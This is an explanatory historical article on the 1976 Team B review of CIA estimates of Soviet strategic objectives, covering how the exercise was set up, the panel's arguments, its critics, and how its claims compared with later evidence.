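# Team B, 1976: The Outside Challenge to CIA Estimates of Soviet Intentions, and Its Critics

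## What was the 1976 exercise, and how was it run?

Team B was a panel of ten specialists who reviewed the United States' secret intelligence on Soviet nuclear forces in the autumn of 1976 and wrote a critique of the official assessment. George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, set it up at the urging of a presidential advisory board that thought the official assessments underestimated the Soviet threat. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel, while two other panels studied technical questions. Pipes's panel concluded that government analysts had for years understated the Soviet leaders' ambitions, and newspapers reported this before the end of the year.

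### The background

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is a formal judgement agreed by the US intelligence agencies and issued by the director of central intelligence. An agency that disagrees can record its dissent. *Breaking the ONE*, a Wilson Center study (Pulcini, 2022), describes how a board of intelligence professionals, retired officers, diplomats and academics produced the estimates in the 1960s. William Colby, who became director in 1973, replaced the board with National Intelligence Officers, each responsible for a subject.

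The estimate at issue was NIE 11-3/8, the yearly estimate of Soviet strategic nuclear forces. The CIA, the State and Defense Departments, the three armed services, the National Security Agency and the Atomic Energy Commission took part in the 1974 edition, according to the source notes in the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*. Senator Gary Hart, in separate views at the end of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), pointed out that the estimate could affect tens of billions of dollars in defence spending and the prospects for arms control.

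American thinking about nuclear weapons then relied heavily on mutual assured destruction, the idea that each side is deterred because the other could destroy it even after being struck first. Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, quantified what this required. *Team B* (Pipes, 1986), an article hostile to the doctrine, summarises his standard as the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still kill between a fifth and a third of the Soviet population and wreck at least half of Soviet industry. McNamara thought 1,000 long-range missiles, 41 submarines and 600 bombers would be enough. On this view, any more weapons were redundant, and defences were harmful because a side that felt safe might be tempted to strike first.

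The doctrine suited détente, the easing of tension with Moscow that President Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger pursued. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced agreements in 1972 that restricted missile defences and froze the number of long-range missile launchers. In 1976 negotiators were working on a second treaty, SALT II.

Meanwhile the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers, by 1969 according to Pipes, and kept building. Its newest missiles, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, could carry several warheads, each with its own target. American planners worried most about accuracy, which they measured by circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of a missile's warheads should land. A warhead that lands close enough can destroy a missile in its concrete silo. With a small enough CEP, a Soviet first strike might destroy most of the American Minuteman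 force on the ground.

Satellite photographs and other "hard" data from technical collection gave analysts a good count of Soviet silos, but to judge the purpose of the buildup they had to interpret "soft" data from writings, speeches and human reports. One interpretation was that Moscow, much like Washington, wanted a secure deterrent. Critics called this mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary reasons as one's own side does and wants the same things. They suspected that the Soviet leaders wanted a war-fighting capability, meaning forces meant to fight, survive and win a nuclear war as well as deter one.

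In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist at the University of Chicago, published evidence the critics could cite that the United States had persistently underestimated Soviet deployments. Most people remembered the opposite error, the earlier "missile gap" of around 1960, when American officials and politicians had warned of a Soviet lead that did not exist. Pipes adds a second cause of alarm, the CIA's decision to raise its estimate of Soviet defence spending from 6–8 per cent of national product to 11–13 per cent. He says this revision fed unease in early 1975, which is doubtful because the CIA's paper on it came out in May 1976, although insiders may have heard of the new data sooner. On the day the paper was released, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, told President Gerald Ford that the revision made no difference to Soviet force strength.

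### From the first proposal to the ground rules

The push for an outside review came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), a part-time body of prominent outsiders who reviewed intelligence for the president. Its members in 1975 included the physicist Edward Teller, the former treasury secretary George Shultz, and Robert Galvin, the head of Motorola. The board's documented effort began on 8 August 1975, when its chairman, the retired admiral George Anderson, handed Ford a letter. Pipes writes that the board first approached Nixon at the beginning of 1975, which cannot be right because Nixon had resigned in August 1974.

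Anderson (1975), in *Letter to Mr. President from George W. Anderson Jr. Admiral USN (Ret.)*, called the 1974 estimate "seriously misleading". He objected mainly to its judgement that, for ten years, the Soviets were extremely unlikely to believe they could attack and escape devastating retaliation. He argued that the drafters had stated this as if it were fact, though the evidence was conflicting and often flimsy. He examined three cases: the accuracy of Soviet missiles, the safety of American missile submarines, and the chances of American bombers getting through at low altitude. He thought the data allowed for a much more accurate Soviet missile than the estimate did, enough to increase the explosive effect on the target almost tenfold. He also complained that the estimate read like a net assessment, a comparison of both sides' forces, though nobody had done the work needed for one.

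His first remedy was competitive analysis, in which a second group judges the same evidence independently and readers compare the results. He also suggested that analysts make their best case that the country faced a serious problem, then their best case that it did not. The 1976 exercise adopted competitive analysis but not this two-sided approach. Kissinger had told Ford in a briefing that morning that the board was "overdoing the strategic estimate a bit", but that the estimates could be improved.

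Colby resisted. According to the *Briefing Notes Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Conflict Through the Mid 1980s*, which set out his position to the board, the August letter reached him only on 9 September, when work on that year's estimate was too far along to divert staff. He doubted that an ad hoc group could be more thorough than the agencies. The agency chiefs unanimously supported his proposal that the board first examine the estimate in preparation and then decide what it wanted.

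According to Pipes, Colby also offered an internal review of the CIA's record on air defence, missile accuracy and Soviet objectives. Pipes quotes Lionel Olmer, the board's executive secretary, who recalled a study of about 75 pages so damning that Bush had "absolutely no option" but to accept an outside challenge. The study did exist, because Pipes told his panel in August 1976 to read a document called *The Track Record in Strategic Estimating*. But the claim that it left Bush no choice is Olmer's recollection, and he worked for the board.

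Ford dismissed Colby in November 1975, and Bush took over early in 1976. In April a committee of the board, consisting of Galvin, Teller and the defence scientist John Foster, renewed the proposal. George Carver, who had to answer it as deputy for the National Intelligence Officers, harshly criticised it in an internal CIA memorandum, *PFIAB Study* (1976). He argued that the committee wanted a list of every unpleasant thing the Soviets might do, with no judgement of how likely each was. Such a list, he wrote, would leave a president at the mercy of "technical shamans", with no way to choose between them. Yet he advised against a fight, and thought a quiet talk with Galvin could separate the workable suggestions from the philosophy behind them.

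The two men met in Galvin's Chicago office on 12 May. Two weeks later Carver, a CIA official, drafted the letter in which the board would propose the rules, and asked Bush's permission to send Galvin what he called "the PFIAB Treaty". Bush wrote on the note, "let her fly!! OK." The CIA therefore helped shape the terms of the exercise.

The rules were settled by June, and Leo Cherne, Anderson's successor, listed twelve in a letter to Bush (*Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (Cherne)*). The agencies would write NIE 11-3/8 as usual, and Cherne called its drafters Team A. On three selected issues, a "B Team" of experts who had no part in that estimate would work independently, using the same information and timetable. The teams would then exchange drafts, meet, revise their own texts if they wished, and comment in writing on each other's. Cherne emphasized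 twice that the discussions should not aim at compromise or consensus. Bush would issue the estimate, and selected readers would receive the B Teams' papers in a separate volume. Finally, a panel of senior officials who used the estimates would review the experiment.

### The three panels

The accuracy panel, under Roland Herbst, studied the new Soviet long-range missiles. The air-defence panel, under Charles Lerch, studied whether Soviet defences could stop bombers flying low. At a joint meeting on 9 September, Herbst told the others that his group thought Soviet guidance instruments were better than the NIE estimated, but admitted that there were no data on the guidance of the SS-18 and SS-19. Lerch and his colleague James Drake had more data than they could evaluate in the time available.

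The third panel examined Soviet strategic objectives, and it is the only one still called Team B. Pipes, who became its chairman, writes that the CIA tried two other people first and that Kissinger refused to release one of them from government service. Pipes was in London that July, working on the Russian Civil War. He had written against détente and consulted for a Washington research centre, but he had no technical background in missiles.

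Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) names four associates under him:

- William Van Cleave, a professor at the University of Southern California and a former member of the SALT delegation
- Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, recently retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency
- Thomas Wolfe of the RAND Corporation, a specialist in Soviet military doctrine
- General John Vogt, retired from the Air Force

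The five advisers were Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence; Foy Kohler, a former ambassador to Moscow; Ambassador Seymour Weiss; Major General Jasper Welch of the Air Force; and Paul Wolfowitz, then a young official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Pipes insists that he chose them, with Bush's approval, taking two names from a CIA list and proposing the rest himself, but the Senate committee found that PFIAB members took an active role in selecting the teams. The panel wrote in its introduction that its members were known for a more sombre view of the Soviet threat, and this choice of members became the main complaint against it.

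Team B said its mandate was to see whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious than the NIEs held and, if so, to explain where the NIEs had gone wrong. Pipes recalls that CIA officials left the scope vague and told him to argue as strongly as he could if he disagreed. The CIA's minutes, *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), partly support his account. In them, Pipes remarks that the board had given no fixed definition of the mandate, and the members agree to produce a "lawyer's brief".

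Those minutes date the first meeting to 18 August. Pipes, writing ten years later, put it on 25 August, which was the second meeting according to the CIA record. By the CIA's dating, the members were already agreeing that the NIE rested on unwarranted assumptions five days before the panel's library of documents was due to be complete, on 23 August. Some of them, Graham above all, knew the estimates well from earlier jobs, so they were not necessarily judging papers they had never seen.

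John Paisley, a retired CIA analyst who served as liaison, gave Team B the same data that Team A was using. Members had to read the most sensitive papers at CIA headquarters in Langley, Virginia. They had twelve weeks, and most worked part-time. Wolfowitz offered two days a week and Graham one. Their briefers included Sherman Kent, the founding figure of American intelligence estimating, and Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon's head of net assessment.

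Pipes writes that early on the CIA asked the panel, through Paisley, not to engage in "recriminations" over old estimates. The panel examined them anyway, reasoning that correcting a single estimate would do little good if the CIA then went back to its old methods. Pipes told the panel on 8 September that Galvin approved. The Senate committee objected that the panel had spent much of its effort on much earlier NIEs, when the agreed task was to produce an alternative to parts of the 1976 NIE.

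### The confrontation and the presentation

The teams exchanged drafts in late October and met at Langley on 5 November. Pipes describes a crowded room, with the two sides facing each other across a long table. Howard Stoertz, who was in charge of the estimate, sat at the back and let his junior staff open. One of them had barely begun when a question from a member of Team B left him speechless, with his mouth open. Pipes is the only source for these details, and he was hardly a neutral observer. The general picture has better support, since the Senate committee also criticised the agencies for sending relatively junior specialists to debate "prestigious and articulate" opponents. It added that the discussions of the two technical subjects had gone well, with real give-and-take.

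On 2 December, Pipes writes, he and the head of Team A presented their findings to PFIAB. Bush attended but did not speak. Pipes listened "with mounting disbelief" as Team A presented an estimate that agreed with his own panel on every essential point. The board asked him only a few perfunctory questions, and someone told him afterwards that its members had been thunderstruck. Pipes is again the only source for this account, and Stoertz later denied in print that the estimators had simply adopted Team B's views. The CIA minutes for that day cover a different meeting, at which Pipes and four colleagues discussed how to get their report declassified. Wolfowitz feared that selective leaks would distort it and discredit the whole effort.

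The list in *Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism* dates the report to 1 December and NIE 11-3/8-76 to 21 December. According to Pipes, all the teams summarised their findings in an auditorium at Langley on the 21st, and Bush thanked them and gave them lunch.

### The leaks and the first reactions

The secret exercise became public on 20 October, before the presidential election, when William Beecher of the *Boston Globe* described Team B's work and named some of its members. Hardly anyone noticed that story or his second one on 17 December. Then on Sunday 26 December the *New York Times* ran a front-page article by David Binder, "New CIA Estimate Finds Soviet Seeks Superiority in Arms", and Team B was in the news for weeks.

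Pipes admits that he spoke to Binder in a hurried interview at Washington's National Airport. He says he agreed only after Binder told him that Bush and Richard Lehman, a senior CIA official, had already talked, and after Lehman confirmed this and encouraged him to do the same. No other account confirms that sequence. The leaks violated explicit instructions from both Bush and Cherne, and the Senate committee could not determine who was responsible.

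The board had proposed the exercise fifteen months before Jimmy Carter beat Ford in November, so it did not originate as a response to his victory. Many commentators still saw Team B as an attempt to constrain Carter, who was about to take office promising to pursue SALT II and cut defence spending. That motive is harder to rule out for the December leaks, because nobody knows who was behind them.

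Pipes tried to calm the controversy in early January 1977 by likening the exercise, in The Harvard Crimson's *CIA Evaluation of Soviet Military Goals*, to a business seeking criticism from a consulting firm. He collected most of the other early reactions in his own article in order to rebut them. Carter declared on 1 January that the United States was still "by far stronger" by most measures. That was a claim about capabilities, a question Team B had not raised. Senator William Proxmire accused the military establishment of crying wolf at budget time. Kissinger, in his last days as secretary of state, told the National Press Club on 10 January that the affair was an effort to "sabotage SALT II". He said that no president would let the Soviet Union gain superiority, and that in any case the concept of supremacy made no sense in the nuclear age. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, called the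 talk of a Soviet drive for superiority absurd.

Although others in Washington were hostile, Pipes also reports that Hubert Humphrey and other senators praised the experiment after Bush testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in closed session on 18 January. The experiment was still unfinished when the CIA's *Status of the A Team* (1977) was written on 12 January, eight days before the Ford administration ended. The memorandum lists the remaining steps, including Team A's written comments on the Team B report and a review by a panel of senior officials, who were to judge whether the exercise had been worthwhile.

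## What did Team B argue, and how good was its reasoning?

Team B disputed some technical points in the official estimates, but its main complaint was that they were wrong about what the Soviet weapons were for. Its report, about 55 pages long, opens with this general argument. Ten short papers on particular weapons and programmes follow, then an account of Soviet aims and an annex that reviews the estimates from 1962 to 1975 for repeated mistakes. The panel said it was not making a net assessment. It set out to describe what the Soviet leaders were striving for without judging their chances, and it conceded that they faced many difficulties.

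### The general case

Team B's argument starts from how the agencies got their information. The Soviet Union was a closed society, human sources were few, and analysts had to suspect any of them of passing on planted stories, so the agencies relied mostly on hard data. Team B thought analysts had drifted into studying what they could measure, and seemed to have written more about each type of Soviet long-range missile than about why Moscow wanted such a force at all.

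Nobody can judge how threatening a missile is without some idea of what its owner wants. Team B compared facts to scattered letters, which mean nothing until a reader arranges them by some system. An analyst who doesn't consciously choose a system will default to his own country's. The result is mirror-imaging, which the panel thought was perhaps the gravest single cause of error in the estimates. The panel traced the American outlook to a commercial culture that regards peace as normal, a democratic culture that regards equality as natural, and a long immunity from attack. People with that background would easily assume that Soviet leaders saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, wanted only enough weapons to deter one, and would rather spend the money on consumers.

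Team B's best support came from the estimates themselves. In 1964 the estimators did not believe that the Soviet Union aimed to match the United States in intercontinental weapons. By 1967 the number of working Soviet launchers had tripled in two years, and the estimators decided that Moscow wanted to narrow the American lead. Around 1970 they concluded that Moscow's goal was rough parity. By Team B's reckoning, they did not treat a search for superiority as a serious possibility until 1974–75. The gloomier reading was available earlier, since Air Force intelligence had dissented in 1966, predicting that the Soviets would not accept inferiority. Team B also caught the estimators arguing in 1965 both that the large American force was spurring the Soviets to build and that fear of an arms race would limit how much they built.

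This record is damaging, but a run of low forecasts does not show why they were low, much less what the Soviet leaders wanted. To judge the leaders' aims, Team B turned to history, doctrine and the leaders' own words.

Team B argued that Russia had probably invaded others more often than others had invaded it, and that its rulers thought they could be secure only at their neighbours' expense. It said Soviet military thought followed Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who treated war as a continuation of politics, and so regarded nuclear weapons as one instrument among many, alongside trade, propaganda and foreign communist parties. Soviet leaders weighed all of these in what they called the "correlation of forces", which included economic strength, morale and social cohesion as well as arms. Under their doctrine, they were to be patient when the balance was against them and press forward when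 it was favourable.

Team B took statements to Soviet audiences very seriously because the party instructed its officials through published texts, and its leaders could not stray far from what they meant without confusing them. It trusted private reassurances to Westerners less, because they were probably meant to influence opinion abroad. According to the panel, the Soviets had debated under Nikita Khrushchev, who led the country until 1964, whether nuclear weapons had made general war suicidal. The debate ended in the mid-1960s with a new doctrine that such a war could be fought and won.

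The panel acknowledged that Moscow would still rather avoid a nuclear war. But it concluded that Soviet leaders ultimately aimed for global hegemony and wanted the greatest superiority they could get, ideally enough to leave the United States with no effective way to retaliate. If they fell short, they would at least seek an advantage that made them "less deterred than we" from using nuclear weapons first as a last resort.

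Team B also thought the Soviet threat could be "cresting, say, in 1980 to 1983" because the buildup was expensive, economic hopes in the Soviet bloc had been frustrated, and the West might recognize the trend and reverse it. This seems to imply that Moscow would have reason to act before it lost its advantage. The declassified report contains no calculation behind those years, and the warning fits poorly with the panel's claim elsewhere that civilian needs did not limit Soviet arms.

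Team B compared Soviet war plans with American deterrence theory, when it should have compared them with American war plans. Its own paper on missiles noted that the United States treated assured destruction as a reserve capability and only one of several standards for its forces. If American planners prepared to fight a nuclear war that their leaders considered a catastrophe, similar Soviet preparations cannot show that Soviet leaders saw such a war differently.

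### The ten weapons papers

The papers were meant to show that the estimates had played down one programme after another. In brief, they argued:

- Long-range and submarine missiles: their growing payload, accuracy and number of warheads pointed to a search for clear superiority.
- Economic restraints: defence had an almost absolute first call on Soviet resources.
- Civil defence: shelters, evacuation drills and protected factories served a plan to keep casualties in a nuclear war below 10 million.
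- Military hardening: the Soviets had protected more than 700 sites against nuclear attack, many of them command posts, because they meant to be able to fight on.
- Mobile missiles: by adding a third stage, the Soviets could quickly turn the medium-range SS-20 into an intercontinental missile.
- The Backfire bomber: with refuelling in flight it could reach the United States, and Soviet factories might build 500 by early 1984.
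- Anti-satellite tests: the Soviets were more determined to develop useful weapons against satellites than the estimates suggested.
- Anti-submarine warfare: the estimates were far too sure that the Soviets could not learn to find American missile submarines.
- Missile defence and directed energy: work on interceptors, lasers and particle beams showed continuing interest despite the 1972 treaty.
- Shorter-range nuclear forces: by leaving out weapons aimed at Europe and China, the estimates hid much of the buildup.

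The panel added that analysts who assessed these programmes one at a time could dismiss each one and miss their combined significance. That warning is sensible, but it holds only if the individual findings are sound. Ten weak indications add up to little if they all depend on the same assumption about Soviet motives.

### The submarine that nobody could find

The anti-submarine paper was important because a Soviet leader who hoped to win a nuclear war needed some way of finding American submarines. Soviet missiles, however accurate, could not destroy submarines hidden at sea, and those submarines could devastate the Soviet Union in reply. According to the 1975 estimate, the Soviets had "little potential" for detecting and tracking them in the open ocean over the next ten years.

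Team B, with help from a retired navy captain, John Prisley, argued that neutralising missile submarines had to be among Moscow's highest defensive priorities. It reasoned that the Soviets knew they lagged in sonar, which finds submarines by sound, and had therefore made a major commitment in the mid-1960s to non-acoustic methods, such as looking for magnetic disturbances or for traces of a submarine's wake at the surface. It added that Soviet spending on anti-submarine research had risen significantly over ten years and that American specialists did not fully understand the technologies involved. The panel therefore found the absence of a deployed system "difficult to understand", and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some non-acoustic systems and would deploy more within a few years.

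A simpler explanation is that the problem was very hard and the research had not solved it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the error easy to see. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% probability that the Soviets have deployed a system, and thinks that American intelligence would have a 50% chance of missing it. If there is no system, there is nothing to see. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is:

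(0.20 × 0.50) ÷ (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or about 11%.

If such a system could never be seen, the chance of missing it would be 1 instead of 0.50, and the answer would stay at 20%. It cannot rise above that, because the chance of missing a real system cannot exceed 1. Heavy Soviet spending might justify a higher starting figure, but with the 0.50 chance of a miss, an analyst who began at 60% would still end lower, at about 43%.

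The panel's inference can feel natural, perhaps because finding nothing does raise the probability of a well-hidden system. Suppose the original 20% consists of 10% for an easily visible system and 10% for an invisible one. Finding nothing rules out the visible kind and raises the probability of the invisible kind from 10% to 11%. If the Soviets do have a system, it is now more likely to be well hidden, but the probability that they have one at all has fallen from 20% to 11%.

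The paper also made a better claim, that the chance of Soviet success was not zero. The estimators had admitted serious gaps in their knowledge of Soviet research, so a firm ten-year forecast was odd. Team B wanted a thorough review by scientists with no stake in the answer. But it overstated its case by saying the estimate implied a probability of zero, since "little potential" does not mean none. Its example of a breakthrough was not very alarming. American researchers had doubled the range of airborne magnetic detection to a mile or more. At an assumed 200 knots, an aircraft that can detect a submarine up to a nautical mile away on either side sweeps about 1,400 square kilometres an hour. It would need a month of continuous flying to cover a million square kilometres once, and the submarine would be moving during that time.

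The Soviets did have a non-acoustic sensor at sea. According to The War Zone's *Video Shows Off Russia's Tiny Fleet Of Titanium-Hulled Sierra II Attack Submarines*, the first versions of a wake-detection device called SOKS emerged in the 1960s. It is designed to detect the changes in water density that a submarine leaves behind. IBTimes UK, drawing on declassified files, reports that a Soviet submarine followed an American one undetected for six days. If SOKS counts as an operational system, Team B's guess was right in a narrow sense, but the absence of evidence was no reason to make that guess.

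Following a fresh wake is much easier than finding submarines across an ocean, and a first strike would require the Soviets to locate nearly all of them at about the same time. Hackaday's *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020) quotes a 1973 CIA report as saying that Soviet anti-submarine capabilities "fall far short of the minimum requirements". A 1974 intelligence report quoted by GeoGarage (2017) said the non-acoustic methods were all unlikely to work at long range.

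Later events partly supported the plea for an open mind. In 1978 the American satellite Seasat produced radar images that showed underwater topography, which scientists had thought hidden from radar, and ship wakes much narrower than theory predicted. The technical report *Soviet oceanographic synthetic aperture radar (SAR) research* describes the scientific controversy that followed. Babcock (1986), in *Soviets Reportedly Step Up Research to Detect U.S. Subs*, reported that American analysts had identified 13 Soviet institutes doing important research in the field, and that one senior intelligence official called the effort "massive". A CIA working group of 60 people could not rule out that radar in space could detect submarines, but the Navy saw no realistic possibility of a significant threat in the 1990s.

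By then the ten years covered by the 1975 estimate had passed, and even the Navy's critics did not claim that the Soviets had a new capability. The balance has not shifted since. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, still describes American missile submarines as extremely difficult to detect, and expects a campaign to hunt them to cost an enormous amount with a highly uncertain result. The estimators' forecast was correct, though too confident for what they knew.

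### Could any evidence have counted against the thesis?

Team B treated Soviet caution much as it treated the missing submarine detector. It agreed that Moscow had generally been prudent and had backed away from confrontations with the United States, even when that meant some humiliation. But it attributed this caution to military inferiority and expected it to fade as the Soviets caught up. Team B explained other awkward facts in similar ways. It argued that Khrushchev had appeared to accept mutual deterrence because the Americans were then far ahead, that Soviet spokesmen who warned Westerners that nuclear war could destroy both sides were addressing a foreign audience, and that Moscow entered arms control talks to inhibit the American response to its buildup.

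None of these readings is absurd, and some are quite plausible. But an expansionist power that is temporarily weak would be expected to act cautiously, and so would a power that mainly wants to be safe. If caution is equally likely in both cases, it does not favor either explanation. Team B could reasonably say that Soviet caution did not refute its thesis, but its near-certainty about Soviet aims was unjustified because much of its other evidence was ambiguous in the same way. For example, deep shelters are useful both to a government that plans a war and to one that fears being attacked.

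The thesis did lead to some predictions that could have proved wrong. It implied that Soviet leaders would take bigger gambles as their forces grew. Team B thought this was already happening, citing Moscow's threat to intervene in the Middle East in 1973 and its support for one side in Angola. It wrote that the Soviets might expect to gain enough superiority within ten years for a "dramatically more aggressive" policy, including direct military challenges to vital Western interests. A decade of growing Soviet strength and continued caution towards the United States would have been evidence against the thesis.

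Even then, a determined defender of Team B could explain why no challenge came. The correlation of forces covered so much that the defender could always call some part of it unfavourable. The report also ended by making the outcome depend on how the West responded, so the defender could credit Western firmness. The estimators' picture of an insecure Soviet Union was hardly easier to refute, since insecurity can explain a force of almost any size.

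Team B recommended a fairer procedure than the one it followed. In *Recommendations of Team "B"*, a memorandum to the president's advisory board, Pipes, Van Cleave and colleagues urged that future estimates set out the reasonable interpretations of the evidence, give the pros and cons of each, and assess how likely each was. Their own report argues for one interpretation and treats the main alternative as a mistake whose causes need explaining. That was perhaps to be expected, since the panel had agreed to write a lawyer's brief, but readers needed to treat the report as an argument for one side.

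### The staff review of February 1977

The most careful early verdict came from the Intelligence Community Staff, which helped the director oversee the agencies. Its draft review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, is dated 14 February 1977 and draws on a rereading of the relevant estimates since 1960. The reviewers had hoped for a logical and well-documented alternative, but they found a view that was "asserted, not documented", with few authoritative references. They also thought it far too simple to say that intelligence had consistently underestimated Soviet aims.

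Yet the reviewers called the report a disturbing portrayal of the agencies' record and supported much of its criticism. Their agreement carries some weight because they worked within the system under attack and had no obvious reason to flatter its accusers. They agreed that analysts had put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives. Work on soft data had declined in the later 1960s and recovered only slowly in the 1970s because the agencies had lost skilled people. The agencies' customers shared the blame, since the State Department and the National Security Council staff had shown little interest in the agencies' views on Soviet policy.

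The staff upheld the charge of mirror-imaging. Estimators had believed that the Soviets were committed to assured destruction and would be satisfied with parity. Documents available at the time, when re-examined later, indicated that Moscow had toyed with assured destruction under Khrushchev and dropped it in the mid-1960s. The staff thought that closer attention to the Soviet rocket forces' origins in the artillery would have led analysts to expect the Soviets to seek superiority. They also saw some mirror-imaging in the assessments of civil defence and economic limits. They rejected the charge on anti-submarine warfare and directed energy, where the estimators had openly discussed how the Soviet approach differed from the American one and had disagreed with Team B after analysis.

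The complaint about hidden net assessments was partly right. The staff found reasonable support for about half of the judgements in several recent estimates that compared the two sides. For example, the warning about American missile silos rested on calculations of how many warheads the Soviets could aim at each one. But the assurance that most alert bombers would survive a submarine missile attack had no explicit analysis behind it, including any of whether the Soviets could deny the bombers enough warning.

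Team B had also suggested that estimators shaded their judgements to suit détente and arms control, but did not allege that anyone had ordered them to. The staff found this hard to accept, and attributed the low missile forecasts of the later 1960s to the evidence analysts had relied on, such as the length of existing construction programmes and the age of the missiles going into the silos. The reviewers wrote that the analysts had theories about why the buildup would stop, but no data and little analysis of what could actually hold back the Soviet arms industry, and still had very little in February 1977.

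## How did its claims compare with what was learned later?

Most of Team B's specific claims about Soviet weapons were overestimates. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff compared Team B's report with the declassified record and concluded that virtually all of its criticisms of the CIA's estimates had proved wrong. Garthoff was hardly neutral, since he had worked on estimates at the CIA and later helped to negotiate SALT. His facts are mostly sound, but his verdict is a little too sweeping, because a few of Team B's points have held up better than he allows.

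### Bombers and mobile missiles

According to Garthoff, the Soviet Union had acquired 235 Backfire bombers by 1984, fewer than half of the 500 that Team B had thought possible. This evidence is among the firmest available, because aircraft are fairly easy to count from satellite photographs.

Team B's claim about the Backfire bomber's range is harder to judge. In 1976 most of the agencies believed the bomber could fly about 2,800 nautical miles out and return without refuelling, while a new CIA analysis put the distance at 1,850 to 2,100. Team B argued that the difference hardly mattered, because every Backfire that Americans had seen carried a refuelling probe, and two refuellings would take even the shortest-range version beyond 3,000 miles. The arithmetic was reasonable. Team B also listed the evidence against an intercontinental role: the Soviets had few tankers, rarely practised refuelling,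 flew short training missions and based the aircraft in the wrong places for reaching America. But it gave more weight to what the bomber could do. The Soviets eventually deployed the Backfire for missions around their own borders, as the CIA had expected.

Team B's claim about the SS-20 also concerned an option open to the Soviets. Nobody in the intelligence agencies doubted that adding a third stage would turn the missile into the intercontinental SS-16. The Soviets never converted any SS-20s or deployed the SS-16. Garthoff counts the claim as a clear error.

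Soviet documents complicate that judgement. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. The papers show that in the mid-1970s Moscow planned to deploy about 260 SS-16s by 1985. The American estimators had given the impression of a small programme, so Team B was right that the Soviets wanted a bigger one. The Soviets dropped the programme because the missile was unsatisfactory, and agreed during the SALT II talks to eliminate it.

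### Civil defence and missile defence

Team B saw no reason the Soviets would fail to keep casualties below 10 million if they continued their efforts. It relied on a 1969 Soviet manual's claim that protective measures could cut losses to 5–8 per cent of the urban population, and on supporting analyses by the US Strategic Air Command.

The CIA's later calculations, which went into the estimate of March 1980, were much grimmer. Garthoff gives the results for three levels of preparation:

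| Soviet preparation | Immediate deaths | Immediate casualties, including deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 85 million | 120 million |
| City shelters full | 60 million | 100 million |
| Shelters full and cities evacuated | 15 million | 40 million |

Even the best case is four times Team B's casualty figure, and it still exceeds that figure if Team B meant only deaths. The best case depends on evacuating the cities before the missiles arrive, which estimators had long said would require several days' warning. These numbers come from models of a war that never happened, so nobody can check them directly.

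The Soviet military had independently reached a similar figure. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, relate a Soviet general's memory of a 1972 command exercise in which briefers told the leadership that an American attack would kill 80 million people and destroy 85 per cent of industry. Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button, and wanted to know whether this was "definitely an exercise". The two calculations may have assumed different attacks, but neither gave Soviet leaders reason for optimism.

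Team B had a point about the neglect of Soviet civil defence. The 1976 estimators admitted that the programme was "more extensive and better developed than we had previously understood". But the CIA had begun to re-examine the evidence before Team B complained.

Team B accepted that the existing Soviet anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system was of limited use, but worried that mobile radars and interceptors, combined with anti-aircraft missiles, "could produce a significant ABM capability". The Soviets never fielded a mobile system. Team B also thought the scale of Soviet research on lasers and particle beams "difficult to overestimate". That research produced no working defence against missiles, though its true scale is less certain. Official estimators had also taken Soviet missile defence seriously, forecasting in the late 1960s as many as 7,000 interceptor launchers. The 1972 treaty and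 its 1974 protocol limited the Soviets to 100.

### Military spending

Team B argued that civilian needs did not limit Soviet arms, relying heavily on the CIA's 1976 estimate, which doubled its earlier figure for Soviet military spending. The evidence for the new estimate included testimony from someone who had examined the 1970 Soviet military budget and found it twice as large as the Americans had thought.

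The revision meant that Soviet forces were costing the Soviet economy far more than analysts had assumed. As Rumsfeld had told Ford, it did not mean that the forces were any stronger. The higher cost suggests that Soviet leaders were willing to spend a great deal on defence, as Team B said. But a country that already spends a larger share of its national product on defence has less room to keep increasing that spending.

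Growth in Soviet military spending was already slowing. Until the early 1980s the agencies believed that spending was growing by 4–5 per cent a year. In 1982 CIA analysts found that growth since 1976 had averaged only about 2 per cent, and that purchases of weapons had hardly grown at all. The agency presented the finding to Congress in 1983. Over six years, growth of 4.5 per cent a year raises spending by 30 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at 2 per cent a year. Garthoff adds that the Soviet leaders had cut back the growth rate at about the time Team B was describing a relentless buildup.

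These figures are uncertain, because the CIA had to reconstruct them and had recently been wrong by a factor of two. Even if the slowdown was real, the economy may not have caused it. Podvig offers more direct evidence that cost mattered, since the expense of converting silos was apparently the main limit on deployment of the new missiles in the 1970s. However, former Soviet officials recalled that the defence industry built more weapons than the armed services had asked for, and resisted cuts because they would cause unemployment. That is quite close to Team B's picture of a military sector with no serious civilian rival, but the motive was to keep factories busy and had little to do with winning a war.

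### Missile accuracy

Roland Herbst's panel addressed a much narrower question, missile accuracy, on which the later evidence is unusually good. In 1974 the agencies agreed that the first Soviet missiles with independently targeted warheads had a CEP no better than about 470 metres. They at first resisted the panel's argument that the missiles were more accurate, but Podvig reports that their estimates after 1976 generally assumed about 400 metres. The figures in Kataev's papers are 650 to 700 metres, so the 1974 estimate already overstated the missiles' accuracy and the revision increased the error.

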